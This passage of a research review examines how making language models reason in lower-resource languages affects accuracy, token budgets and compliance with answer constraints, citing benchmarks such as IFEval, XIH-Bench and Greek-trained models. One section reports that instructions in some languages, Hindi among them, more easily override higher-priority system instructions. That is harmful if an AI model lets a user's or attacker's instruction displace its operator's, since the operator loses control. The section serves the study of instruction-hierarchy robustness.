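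To see which steps go missing, Zhang and colleagues used another model to turn English solutions into lists of required intermediate results, then checked whether each trace established them. On medium problems, Qwen3-4B established 78% of the required results in English, 74% in French, 19% in Telugu and 12% in Swahili.

In one problem, the model had to take a quarter of 1,000 and then a third of the remainder. Its Swahili trace correctly gave the quarter as 250, but the model then took a third of 250 without ever calculating the remaining 750. In another Swahili trace, it skipped calculating the discounted price and applied tax to the original price. Both questions were in English, but the model may still have garbled a condition when restating it in Swahili.

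Many Swahili traces also got stuck in loops. Zhang and colleagues checked each trace a quarter of the way through its token budget and restarted it if it had begun to repeat itself. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 4.8% to 35.2% in Swahili, but only from 8.0% to 8.8% in Telugu. Restarting every trace, looping or not, raised Swahili accuracy to just 14.4%. Loops therefore explain a good part of this model's failures in Swahili but very few of its failures in Telugu.

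### Few traces to learn from

Models learn to write long traces from examples, nearly all of which are in English or Chinese. To measure how much this matters, the Berkeley team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 1,000 English traces, and separately on machine translations of the same traces into each target language. They tested each model with questions and traces in the target language. On MATH-500, accuracy averaged over the nine languages was 33.4% after English training and 78.3% after training on the translations.

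Some of that gain comes from responding in the right language more often. On AIME, about 22% of the English-trained model's responses were in the wrong language and so scored zero, compared with around 1% after training on the translations. If the rates were similar on MATH-500, this difference could account for at most half of the 45-point gain.

A small amount of training in the target language can also improve accuracy more than a large amount in English. On MMLU-ProX, training on 1,000 Telugu traces gave 34.0% accuracy in Telugu, compared with 15.5% from 20,000 English traces. In French, the English traces gave higher accuracy than the French ones, 66.2% compared with 59.5%. Apparently, a model that already handles a language well can reuse much of what it learned in English, but for Telugu it needs examples in the language itself.

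Heavy training in English and Chinese may even weaken a model's ability in other languages. The Brown-led team gave MGSM questions in Telugu to s1-14B and to a distilled DeepSeek model more than twice its size, without requiring either to reason in Telugu. The s1 model, trained on 1,000 English examples, scored 59.6%, while the distilled model, trained on 800,000 English and Chinese examples, scored 14.4%. The team suspects that the longer training made the distilled model forget some of its lower-resource languages, although the two models differ in other ways too.

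### How token fertility shrinks a budget

High token fertility may also lower accuracy, because it leaves less room for reasoning under a token cap. A language's fertility depends on the text that developers used to build the tokenizer. As *The African Language Tax* (2026) explains, users can't reduce it without switching models. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites earlier work that found that the number of tokens needed varies 2- to 15-fold between languages.

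Greek is towards the lower end of that range. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) found that Greek needs 2.32, 2.39 and 2.51 times as many tokens per word as English in three model families, or about 2.4 times on average.

Suppose a model has 4,096 tokens for its trace. In a language that takes 2.4 times as many tokens per word as English, the trace can hold only as much text as about 1,700 tokens of English (4,096 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 1,707). The table applies this to a 2,000-word solution, assuming English takes 1.3 tokens per word.

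| | English | Language at 2.4 times the fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.3 | 3.12 |
| Words that fit in 4,096 tokens | about 3,150 | about 1,310 |
| Tokens needed for 2,000 words | 2,600 | 6,240 |
| Result | finishes with room to spare | stops about two-thirds of the way through |

To give both languages the same room, the experimenter would have to raise the second cap to about 9,830 tokens.

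The calculation assumes that both languages use the same number of words, but Swahili can use fewer. The single word "nitaanza", for example, means "I will start". Comparing tokens per word therefore exaggerates how much Swahili reasoning a cap cuts off. Comparing token counts for the same passage in both languages is better.

The Berkeley team capped responses at 32,768 tokens. On AIME questions, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model's responses averaged 12,100 tokens in English, 23,000 in Swahili and 31,100 in Telugu. The Telugu average is so close to the cap that most of those responses must have reached or nearly reached it. Fertility and looping both make traces longer, so we can't tell from the averages alone how much each contributed.

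*The Token Tax* (2025) describes a broader test of the link between fertility and accuracy, covering ten models and five subjects. Higher fertility went with lower accuracy in all 50 model-subject combinations, and the relationship was statistically significant in 24. But languages with little training text also tend to have high fertility, so this doesn't show that fertility itself lowers accuracy.

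Running out of tokens is unlikely to explain the loss on short problems. The s1 models could use up to 8,000 tokens to solve school mathematics problems, and their traces in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali averaged somewhat over 3,000, so most traces probably fit within the limit.

### What remains after equal training

If scarce training traces explained the whole gap, it would disappear once a model had seen as much reasoning in Swahili as in English. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) came close to testing this in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*. For each of five languages, they trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same questions and answers in that language. One version learned from reasoning traces in that language and the other from English traces, each with about 10 billion training tokens.

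Averaged over five tests, the versions with English traces led by only 1.9 points in Spanish, 2.7 in French, 3.1 in both German and Chinese, and 3.5 in Swahili. The Swahili results varied considerably between tests.

| Test, with questions in Swahili | English traces | Swahili traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 89.7% | 93.2% | +3.5 |
| Programming (HumanEvalPlus) | 84.5% | 82.7% | −1.8 |
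| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 52.7% | 49.4% | −3.3 |
| General knowledge (Global-MMLU-Lite) | 66.0% | 62.0% | −4.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 59.7% | 47.7% | −12.0 |

Swahili traces were better than English traces for school mathematics but much worse for competition problems, so equal training removes most of the loss on ordinary tasks but not on the hardest. The model averaged 67.0% on the Swahili tests when trained on Swahili traces and 38.0% when trained only in English. Training in Swahili therefore mattered far more than the choice of trace language.

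Lasbordes and colleagues then tried a layer swap, replacing the Swahili-trained model's middle layers with those of the English-trained model. These layers had changed in similar ways whatever the training language. After the swap, the model still reasoned in Swahili, and its average gap shrank from 3.5 points to 1.4, though it was still about 9 points behind on AIME. Since the model improved without switching languages, at least part of the 3.5-point gap came from weaker reasoning and not from writing in Swahili.

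Understanding the question remained a problem too. The model trained on Swahili traces averaged 67.0% on Swahili questions and 72.4% on English versions of them, even though its fine-tuning included no English. This 5-point difference is larger than the average drop in score from reasoning in Swahili.

The training data were machine translations, and Lasbordes and colleagues argue that better translations would narrow the gap further. The match was also inexact because they equalised the number of tokens, not examples, and discarded any example longer than 32,000 tokens, which removed more of the Swahili data. Swahili was the only lower-resource language they tested. Kirouane and Petrocheilos provide some support from Greek, having found no clear difference in accuracy between Greek and English reasoning traces after controlling for the questions and the answer language.

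But few available models have had this kind of training, so forcing an ordinary open-weight model to reason in Swahili will probably cause losses closer to those Tam and colleagues found.

### When a lost condition looks like disobedience

A model has to take into account both the conditions in a question and any instructions about the answer. If either is missing from the trace, the answer probably won't reflect it. If the shopping problem above also included the instruction "Give the total after the discount", a model that skipped the discounted price would make a mathematical error and break an instruction with the same mistake. A compliance checker would record only the broken instruction.

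Unfinished traces can also make a model look less compliant in a lower-resource language. Suppose a model meets a format constraint 90% of the time in both English and Swahili when it finishes its trace. If all of its English traces finish but 20% of its Swahili traces loop until they reach the length limit, its measured compliance will be 90% in English and 72% in Swahili (0.9 × 0.8). A study should therefore report both its compliance scores and how many traces finished.

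Instructions about the end of an answer, such as a fixed closing line, are especially likely to be broken because a truncated response never reaches that point. The Berkeley team classified the 70-billion-parameter model's wrong answers by their main error. Failure to produce proper output accounted for 0.7% of wrong answers when the model reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the target language. This category includes both missing answer boxes and endless repetition, so it combines broken format instructions with breakdowns in the text.

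The loss is smaller on easy tasks, but school mathematics may not be easy enough to avoid it. s1-14B still lost 10 points on English questions when it reasoned in Swahili. A task that the model gets right almost every time in both languages, such as naming a capital city, would be safer.

A restatement like the one Kang and colleagues used could also help distinguish the two kinds of failure. An experimenter could let the model finish its Swahili trace, add a sentence repeating the constraint, and then have it answer. If compliance recovers, the model had probably forgotten the constraint while reasoning. If the model still breaks it, forgetting is a less likely explanation.

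## Do constraints on the answer hold when the language changes?

Kwon and colleagues found that models follow instructions about the answer far more often than instructions about the trace. It is less clear whether models still follow instructions about the answer when the language of the trace changes. Few experiments have tested this directly by changing only the reasoning language. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that changed something else, such as whether the model reasoned at all or the language of the prompt.

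### A small test in Thai

Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) report one direct test in *Typhoon T1*, using a 3-billion-parameter model that can reason in English or in Thai, which they class as a low-resource language. They trained it on 41,755 examples with English traces and 1,565 with Thai traces. By default, it usually reasons in the language of the prompt. To force a language, they told it to think only in English or only in Thai, and to answer in the language of the query. IFEval's prompts are in English, so the prompt and the requested answer language stayed the same while the requested reasoning language changed.

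| Benchmark | No forcing | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (verifiable constraints) | 51.76% | 48.98% | 44.73% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.12% | 46.17% | 48.29% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.91% | 26.56% | 25.67% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 67.90% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The model met fewer of IFEval's constraints when told to reason in Thai, scoring 4.25 points lower than in English. It did slightly better at mathematics in Thai, so the lower IFEval score doesn't look like a general loss of reasoning ability.

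The evidence is weak, though. The two IFEval scores correspond to passing 265 and 242 of the 541 prompts, a difference of 23. That difference is statistically significant at the 5% level only if no more than about 137 prompts switched between pass and fail when the language changed. Taveekitworachai and colleagues report only the totals, so readers can't check this. They also don't report how many IFEval traces were in Thai. If the model kept reasoning in English on some prompts, the effect of Thai would look smaller than it is.

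Another concern is that the scores may partly measure the reasoning traces, because the team used the default settings of a public evaluation toolkit and mentions no step for removing them.

Instructing the model to use one language also lowered its scores, whichever language was specified. Its programming score fell to zero in both languages, and its IFEval score fell by 2.8 points even when it was told to use English, which it would normally have used anyway. A fair estimate of the effect of Thai therefore requires comparing forced Thai with forced English rather than with no forcing.

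The experiment by Xu and Zhang described earlier comes close to a second direct test, but its score mixed instruction adherence with general quality.

Two other papers have models suitable for studying this question, but their main tests do not include verifiable constraints. In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to reason entirely in German, French, Italian or Spanish, then tested them on six benchmarks of mathematics, science, reading and general knowledge. The main tests of the Japanese-reasoning model in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* cover code, mathematics, science and culture.

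Zhu and Wang plan a more relevant experiment, though their study is mainly about efficiency. After a model finishes a trace, they intend to copy its internal state and have it write the answer in each of eight languages from that trace. This would separate the effect of the trace language from that of the answer language.

### What thinking does to constraints in English

A reasoning trace can change compliance whatever its language. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on English instructions, with and without a request to reason step by step before answering, but did not vary the language of the reasoning. On IFEval, every model but one met fewer constraints when it reasoned. Meta's Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%. On ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 harder instructions in which some constraints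 depend on others, all the models did worse when they reasoned.

Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 cases to see what went wrong. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual demands on wording, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt compliance when the model focused on content and neglected a simple rule, such as a word limit, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule. For example, some models added English text to answers that were supposed to be entirely in another language.

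To look for a cause, the team measured what they call constraint attention. When a model writes a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weight on token *j* is

exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) ÷ Σᵢ exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

where *q* is a vector computed from the most recent token, *k*ⱼ is a vector computed from token *j*, *d* is the length of these vectors, and the sum runs over all the earlier tokens. Constraint attention measures how much of this weight goes to the words in the prompt that state the constraints.

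Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the words in each prompt that state its constraints, then ran the prompt with and without reasoning. They compared attention to those words only while the model was writing its answer. Attention was lower with reasoning, across both benchmarks and different models and layers. They suggest that this may explain at least part of the drop in compliance.

Longer reasoning traces could cause some of the decline. Suppose a constraint takes up 10 tokens of a 100-token prompt, and an attention head weights every token equally. When the answer begins, the constraint gets 10% of the weight if there is no trace, and 0.9% (10 ÷ 1,100) after a 1,000-token trace. If the same reasoning took 2,400 tokens in a language that the tokenizer splits into more tokens, the constraint would get 0.4% (10 ÷ 2,500). Real attention heads are far more selective, so the example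 shows only why a longer trace might matter.

The measure also counts only attention to the constraint as worded in the prompt. If the trace restates the rule and the model attends to the restatement, constraint attention falls even though the model is still tracking the rule. This limitation matters for other languages because a Swahili trace may translate a forbidden English word that an English trace could repeat exactly. The model would then have to go back to the prompt, or translate again, to know which word to avoid. Nobody seems to have measured constraint attention for traces in languages other than English.

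### Four attempts to undo the damage

Li and colleagues also tested four remedies. They put examples of typical failures and their corrections in the prompt, asked the model to review and revise its draft, let the model decide whether to reason, and trained a separate classifier to make that decision. The table gives the IFEval scores of five of the models.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Examples | Self-review | Model decides | Classifier decides |
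|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 87.4% | 87.6% | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 44.5% | 84.3% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 36.8% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 63.4% | 74.3% | 59.7% | 68.8% |

Self-review worked well for the stronger models, and some scored higher with it than they did without reasoning. Adding examples helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but badly hurt the Llama models. The classifier was the most reliable method, though 10 of the 13 models in the full results still scored lower with it than when they never reasoned.

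The last two remedies skip the trace when it is likely to do harm, so they don't help someone who wants a trace to read. Self-review is more promising for a model that has to reason in Swahili, because it makes the model recheck the constraints after the trace.

Training a model to reason can reduce its instruction compliance more than prompting it to reason does. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) compares three reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, using the strict prompt-level score on IFEval. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama-3.3-70B scored 78.74%, compared with 90.38% for the original, and s1-32B scored 58.04%, compared with 80.96%. We can't tell from these comparisons how much of each drop came from writing a reasoning trace and how much came from other changes the training made to the model.

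### The same model with thinking on and off

Senthil Kumar's comparison of Qwen3 models with thinking on and off avoids that problem because it uses the same weights and English prompts for both. The last two columns show the share of prompts that passed in only one mode.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change (points) | Passed only with thinking | Passed only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
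| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48% | 58.96% | −3.52 | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01% | 70.61% | −2.40 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05% | 73.75% | −1.30 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52% | 75.97% | −0.55 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16% | 73.94% | −2.22 | 4.6% | 6.8% |

Thinking slightly lowered every model's total score, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. In four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, by contrast, 19% to 24% switched, and the totals stayed level or rose by up to 3.3 points. So the harm that Li and colleagues found isn't universal, and it may be smaller in models with a built-in thinking mode than in chat models that are prompted to reason.

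The effect of thinking depended on the type of constraint. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types into three groups. Five "planning" types require the model to count or coordinate across the whole answer. Nine "precision" types depend on exact local form, so one stray comma can cause a failure. The other 11 showed no stable pattern. Across the Qwen3 models, thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points on planning constraints and lowered it by 8.5 points on precision constraints.

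That split partly results from how the constraints were grouped, because the groups were based on the Qwen3 results. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test, since the groups were already fixed. Thinking raised all four models' scores on planning constraints by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered their scores on precision constraints by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

Longer answers explain much of the precision loss, since they offer more chances for small errors. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss in Qwen3 shrank to about 2 points. Longer traces went with slightly worse compliance on planning constraints but slightly better compliance on precision constraints, which counts against the simple explanation that a long trace crowds out the instructions.

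Mentioning a rule in the trace doesn't ensure that the answer will follow it, either. Senthil Kumar used a small model, trained to judge search results, to score how relevant each trace was to its constraint. For planning constraints, relevance had almost no correlation with compliance (0.02). The most relevant traces were in cases where the model met the constraint without thinking but broke it with thinking. So a trace that correctly restates the rule doesn't guarantee a compliant answer, whether it is in Swahili or English.

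### Prompts in other languages

Many more studies change the language of the prompt. Zeng and colleagues (2025) built Marco-Bench-MIF, a version of IFEval in 30 languages, and found an accuracy gap of 25% to 35% between higher- and lower-resource languages. Poor translation causes some gaps of this kind. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Marco-Bench-MIF team found machine-translated prompts understate accuracy by 7% to 22% compared with prompts adapted to each language, largely because English rules such as capitalisation stop making sense. Cross-Lingual IFEval (Ojewale and colleagues, 2025) also consists mainly of English prompts translated into other languages: French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba, which is by far the lowest-resource of the five.

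Jayakumar and colleagues adapted IFEval more carefully for 14 Indian languages. They replaced references to the President of the USA with the Prime Minister of India, for example, and had native speakers check the prompts. The table shows the share of 321 matched prompts for which each model met every constraint, using loose scoring.

| Model | English | Hindi | Telugu | Sanskrit | Average of 14 Indian languages |
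|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 92.8% | 88.5% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.2% | 78.5% | 72.0% | 64.8% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 74.1% | 62.0% | 54.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6% | 53.6% | 33.0% | 32.4% | 38.2% |

The average drop from English ranges from about 5 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 43 for Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest models of late 2025 had closed most of the gap, but the kind of small open-weight models that researchers usually use in experiments on reasoning language had not.

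The translated prompts usually call for an answer in the same language, so the languages of the prompt and the answer usually changed together. A model might understand a Telugu constraint and still struggle to write Telugu that satisfies it. There is some sign of this in the results, where models were good at leaving out forbidden words but much worse at including required ones, which depends on writing the exact form of the word.

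Some prompts required an answer in English, which keeps the answer language fixed. This constraint was harder to follow than the other types. For Hindi prompts, the gap to English was 28 points on this constraint, compared with 11 to 16 points on the others. For the Llama and Aya models, the gap on this constraint was over 50 points across the Indian languages. Switching languages between the prompt and the answer seems to be difficult in itself. A model that reads an English prompt, reasons in Swahili and answers in English has to switch twice, although it can refer back to the English text in its prompt.

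### When two instructions conflict

A model also has to follow the right instruction when two conflict. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) tests this with XIH-Bench, a set of 78,894 test items in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. Each conflict pairs instructions from two levels of the hierarchy (system, user and tool), in the same language or in different ones.

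The conflicts are of four types. The lower-priority instruction may call for a different output format, tell the model to answer a question about a passage it should be translating, request access without the right code, or give the model a different persona.

Moon and colleagues report a compliance ratio, which is the model's score with the conflicting instruction divided by its score without it. A model that follows a format 80% of the time without the conflicting instruction and 60% of the time with it has a ratio of 75% (60 ÷ 80). The division keeps a model from appearing disobedient just because it performs worse at the task in Hindi. However, a model that performs poorly even without the conflicting instruction can still get a high ratio.

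They tested 13 models. The table shows the average ratio for six of them, by the language of the higher-priority instruction.

| Model | English | German | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.1% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.9% | 90.9% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 59.3% | 59.7% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.5% | 51.7% | 54.5% | 47.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36.5% | 40.6% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
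| Qwen3-30B | 20.0% | 20.9% | 20.2% | 25.2% |

Language hardly mattered for GPT-5, which stayed above 95% in all six languages, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's results differed by 15 points between English and Chinese. Qwen3-30B did best with Chinese instructions and Mistral Small with German ones. Their developers emphasise these languages, and Moon and colleagues argue that a language's authority comes from the model's training rather than from the language itself.

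A language that strengthens a developer's instruction can also strengthen an attacker's. Lower-priority instructions were generally hardest to override when written in English, and Hindi was among the easiest languages to override. Averaged over the three pairings of sources, the ratio was about 61% when an English instruction outranked a Hindi one, and 51% when a Hindi instruction outranked an English one.

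Twelve of the 13 models also did slightly better when the two instructions were in different languages, by an average of 3 points. The difference in language may help a model distinguish the two sources, though the experiment doesn't show what happens inside the model.

XIH-Bench provides little direct evidence about traces, because the researchers set the GPT models to low reasoning effort and used Qwen3 versions that don't think before they answer. If the results carry over to traces, a system instruction that the model restates in Swahili in its trace might have less force against a user's English command, just as a Hindi instruction has less force than an English one. Or the change of language might make the instruction and the command easier to tell apart. Testing this would require giving such conflicts to a model that reasons at length in each language.

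### Answers in the wrong language

An instruction to answer in a particular language is also a verifiable constraint, since a language detector can check it. Shafique and Marchisio, who found that models' traces often returned to English on harder problems, also checked the language of the answers. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the answers switched along with the traces. From the easiest level of mathematics problems to the next, the share of answers in the right language fell from 98.1% to 0.5% in Bengali and from 85.3% to 1.6% in Swahili.

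In that experiment, the model had to reason and answer in the language of the question. To test whether the first requirement interferes with the second, Shafique and Marchisio dropped the instruction about the reasoning language for two models and kept the one about the answer language.

It didn't help. On the hardest problems, the DeepSeek model still answered in the right language less than 90% of the time in six of the eight languages. For Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, the number of languages below 90% rose from six to seven. Accuracy barely changed in either model.

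But this is a weaker test of the reasoning language than it appears, because the models largely ignored the instruction about the trace. With or without it, both models wrote less than 90% of their traces in the question's language in six of the eight languages, so the traces may have been much the same either way. A prefill would have given a sharper contrast.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 answered in Arabic without ever reasoning in it. OLMo-3-7B-Think rarely reasoned in Chinese at any level of difficulty, but the share of its answers in Chinese dropped from 77.6% at the easiest level to 13.9% at the next. So a model can answer in a different language from its trace, and it can stop answering in the required language even when the trace changes little. In these examples, the drift is always from a scarcer language towards a dominant one. Reasoning in Swahili and then answering in English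 runs the other way, and may well be easier.

### What to expect from a trace in a lower-resource language

The 25% to 35% gap between prompt languages is not a reliable estimate of the gap between trace languages. In mathematics, a lower-resource prompt harmed one model more than a lower-resource trace did, but harmed another much less than the trace did. There is no reason to expect a steadier relationship for constraints. The prompt-language studies also tend to change the answer language.

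The type of constraint is a better guide. Planning constraints benefit from thinking, presumably because the model can use the trace to count and organise. If it reasons badly in Swahili, it could lose that benefit, so compliance with these constraints should fall most. Thinking doesn't help with many precision constraints, such as a ban on commas, so the language of the trace may matter little for them. Required and forbidden words are a likely exception, because the trace may contain only a translation of the word. These predictions are guesses from English-only results, and the Thai experiment can't confirm them because it reports only a single total.

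Changing the language probably has little effect on how well the strongest models follow simple constraints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost almost nothing by thinking. GPT-5 lost about 6 points when prompts were in Indian languages, and language barely affected it when instructions conflicted. But none of these tests made a strong model reason at length in a language like Swahili or Yoruba, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

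The missing experiment, running IFEval in English with a prefill to set the reasoning language, wouldn't be hard to do on an open-weight model. If changing the reasoning language switches 15% to 20% of the prompts between pass and fail, as turning on thinking can, a single run of all 541 prompts would reliably detect only differences of more than 3 or 4 points. Detecting smaller effects would require repeated runs or more prompts.

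The results would also need to distinguish violated constraints from more general output failures. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that models they had trained to reason in Greek left out the requested answer format about a quarter of the time, until further training reduced this to 2.5%. An answer that switches to the wrong language can also fail several constraints at once, including required words and letter counts. Counting each of these failures separately would make one error look much worse than it is.

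## What happens to compliance when a model is trained to think in another language?

Instructions and prefills push a model into a language it rarely reasons in, whereas training can make it reason in that language by default. But training also changes other behaviour, so if a model follows fewer instructions afterwards, the cause could be the new language or something else in the training. The most detailed evidence is for Greek.

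### Four models that learned to reason in Greek

In August 2026, Kirouane and Petrocheilos reported results for four open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two generations of NVIDIA's Nemotron (NemotronH and Nemotron-3.5). All four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They have 21 to 36 billion parameters but use about 4 billion per token, so they need roughly the same amount of compute to run.

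The study describes Greek as a low-resource language in its title but as mid-resource in its limitations section. Greek has its own open models, so the results may not carry over to Swahili or Yoruba.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The team used 118,092 examples, about half of which included a reasoning trace. For most of the examples with traces, they translated questions from public English datasets, had commercial models write new solutions in Greek, and kept a trace only if its answer matched the known one. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged.

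The first version of this training made the Qwen model reason in Greek about Greek questions even when told to use English. The team then retrained the models on matched pairs, each containing a Greek problem and its reasoning trace alongside English versions of both. The four released models were trained this second way.

The main test has 5,156 Greek questions: 1,345 on school mathematics, 3,267 on commonsense and 544 on logic. Each prompt includes an instruction to end with a set line, such as "The answer is B", so format fallback measures how often a model breaks that instruction. A trace counts as Greek if at least 90% of its letters, excluding code and formulas, are Greek.

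Before training, no trace from Qwen, GPT-OSS or NemotronH passed that test. Most of Qwen's traces mixed Greek with English. After training, between 97.4% and 98.1% of the released models' traces were in Greek. The table shows the results for the answer line. The "before" column and the Nemotron figures are averages of the published results for the three subjects, weighted by number of questions.

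| Model | Fallback before | Fallback after | Greek traces after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1.2% | 24.1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-OSS, first version | 4.0% | 70.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-OSS, repaired version | 4.0% | 26.1% | 98.1% |
| NemotronH | 6.8% | 5.8% | 97.4% |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 2.0% | 14.1% | 98.1% |

Missing answer lines also made the models look worse at reasoning. Qwen's mathematics score fell from 92.9% to 83.3% after training. Among answers that included the line, the score was 96.0% before and 95.8% after. Those answers may have been to easier questions, but most of the drop seems to be a loss of format compliance.

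### Is Greek to blame for the missing answer lines?

On English questions, which the trained models reasoned about in English, fallback was 3% for Qwen and 5% for the first GPT-OSS version. The main English test contains only school mathematics, so the fair comparison is with Greek mathematics questions, where the rates were 18% and 35%. That gap is smaller than the one between the headline figures. The languages of the question and answer also changed along with the language of the trace, so the comparison doesn't isolate the trace's effect.

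Kirouane and Petrocheilos got a better comparison by accident when, while preparing a later test, they ran the released Qwen model on the Greek questions with thinking off. Its fallback rate was 1.1%, compared with 24.1% with thinking on. The model could evidently write the line in reply to a Greek question, but often failed to after a Greek trace. GPT-OSS fits the same pattern. It writes a trace even with thinking off, and its first version left out the line 67% of the time in that mode.

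So the trace contributes to the failure, at least for Qwen. It is harder to say whether the trace's language contributes, because that requires knowing the same trained model's fallback rate on Greek questions with English traces. The team told the models to think in English about 1,000 Greek questions, but they report only the language of those traces, not how many answers had the requested line.

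Other results count against Greek as the main cause. The team trained one Qwen configuration three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. These runs used the earlier, Greek-only recipe.

| Seed | Fallback | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10% | 76.2% |
| 43 | 41% | 68.7% |
| 44 | 3% | 76.4% |

In all three runs, the typical trace was entirely in Greek. So a model can reason in Greek and still nearly always give the requested line, but the same recipe can also produce a model that omits it 41% of the time. The released Qwen model's omission rate of 24% is well within this range, so it is little help in predicting the result of a second run.

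The training recipe also mattered. The team compared three ways to train Qwen with the two halves of the Greek data, measuring fallback with thinking off and the share of empty traces with thinking on.

| Recipe | Fallback | Empty traces |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with traces only | 2–12% | 0% |
| Both halves mixed together | 12% | 23.6% |
| Examples with traces, then both halves | 33–40% | 0–1.3% |

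The fallback test had no trace, so the language of the trace can't directly explain these differences. The extra stage of training seems to have made the models less likely to end with the requested line. The ranges don't include the unlucky seed, though, which used the first recipe and reached 41%.

NemotronH switched to Greek without an overall rise in fallback, but its fallback rate rose from 6.6% to 39.9% on logic questions and fell from 8.3% to 1.7% on mathematics. Its traces also hit the length limit less often after training, which may have hidden some of the harm.

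The GPT-OSS repair is stronger evidence that Greek reasoning itself doesn't make the model omit the requested line. The team added a small set of examples, 2% of the data, that had no trace and ended with the line. Fallback dropped from 70% to 26%, and the traces stayed in Greek. Such a small change shouldn't have helped so much if Greek reasoning were the cause.

The study's one controlled test of trace language measured accuracy. In an early comparison, accuracy was 17.5 points lower in Greek than in English, largely because the English questions were easier. When the team kept the questions and answer language the same and changed only the trace language, the difference was 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 2 points. The test therefore found no clear effect, though it couldn't rule out one of a few points. The team didn't report fallback for this comparison, so the test can't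 answer the question about format.

A smaller test measured whether models followed a different instruction, to address the reader formally or informally. Another model judged up to 46 replies from each. Qwen complied in 45 replies before training and 42 after, while GPT-OSS went from 38 to 39, NemotronH from 40 to 44, and Nemotron-3.5 from 37 to 43. With so few replies, the counts are only a rough guide, but they show no consistent decline in compliance with this kind of instruction.

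The most likely explanation is that the models learned to write Greek traces but did not reliably learn to finish an answer after one. Greek may have made that harder, but the variation between seeds and recipes is large enough to produce the failure on its own.

### "Think in English"

Training a model to use one language can also make it ignore a request for another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested this in both directions, with 1,000 Greek questions and 1,100 English ones.

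| Model | Told to think in English about a Greek question | Told to think in Greek about an English question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, trained on Greek only | 0% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.6, released | 44.8% | 83.7% |
| GPT-OSS, released | 62.5% | 93.3% |
| NemotronH, released | 0% | 87.5% |
| Nemotron-3.5, released | 0% | 92.7% |

The original Qwen model always obeyed "reason in English", but when told to reason in Greek, it wrote 72% of its traces in English and none fully in Greek. Training with the Greek-only recipe reversed this preference, and the model then failed to obey "reason in English" in all 1,000 attempts.

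It could still reason in English, and did so for English questions, but it no longer responded to the instruction. Matched pairs partly restored compliance in Qwen, though 30% of traces mixed the two languages and another 25% were still fully Greek. In GPT-OSS, compliance fell from 95% in the version trained only on Greek to 62.5% in the released version.

The team can't explain why two models comply and two don't. All four had the same training data and recipe, and all matched the language of the question almost perfectly. How well a model matches the question's language by default therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will obey an instruction to use another.

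These failures also differ from those of models without this training, which usually drifted back to English when told to use a language with less training text. The trained models stuck to Greek when asked for English, even though English has far more training text. At least in this case, the habit that the latest training reinforced mattered more than the amount of text in each language.

### Rewarding the answer line

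Reinforcement learning can show a model what happens when it leaves out the answer line, which supervised fine-tuning never does. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

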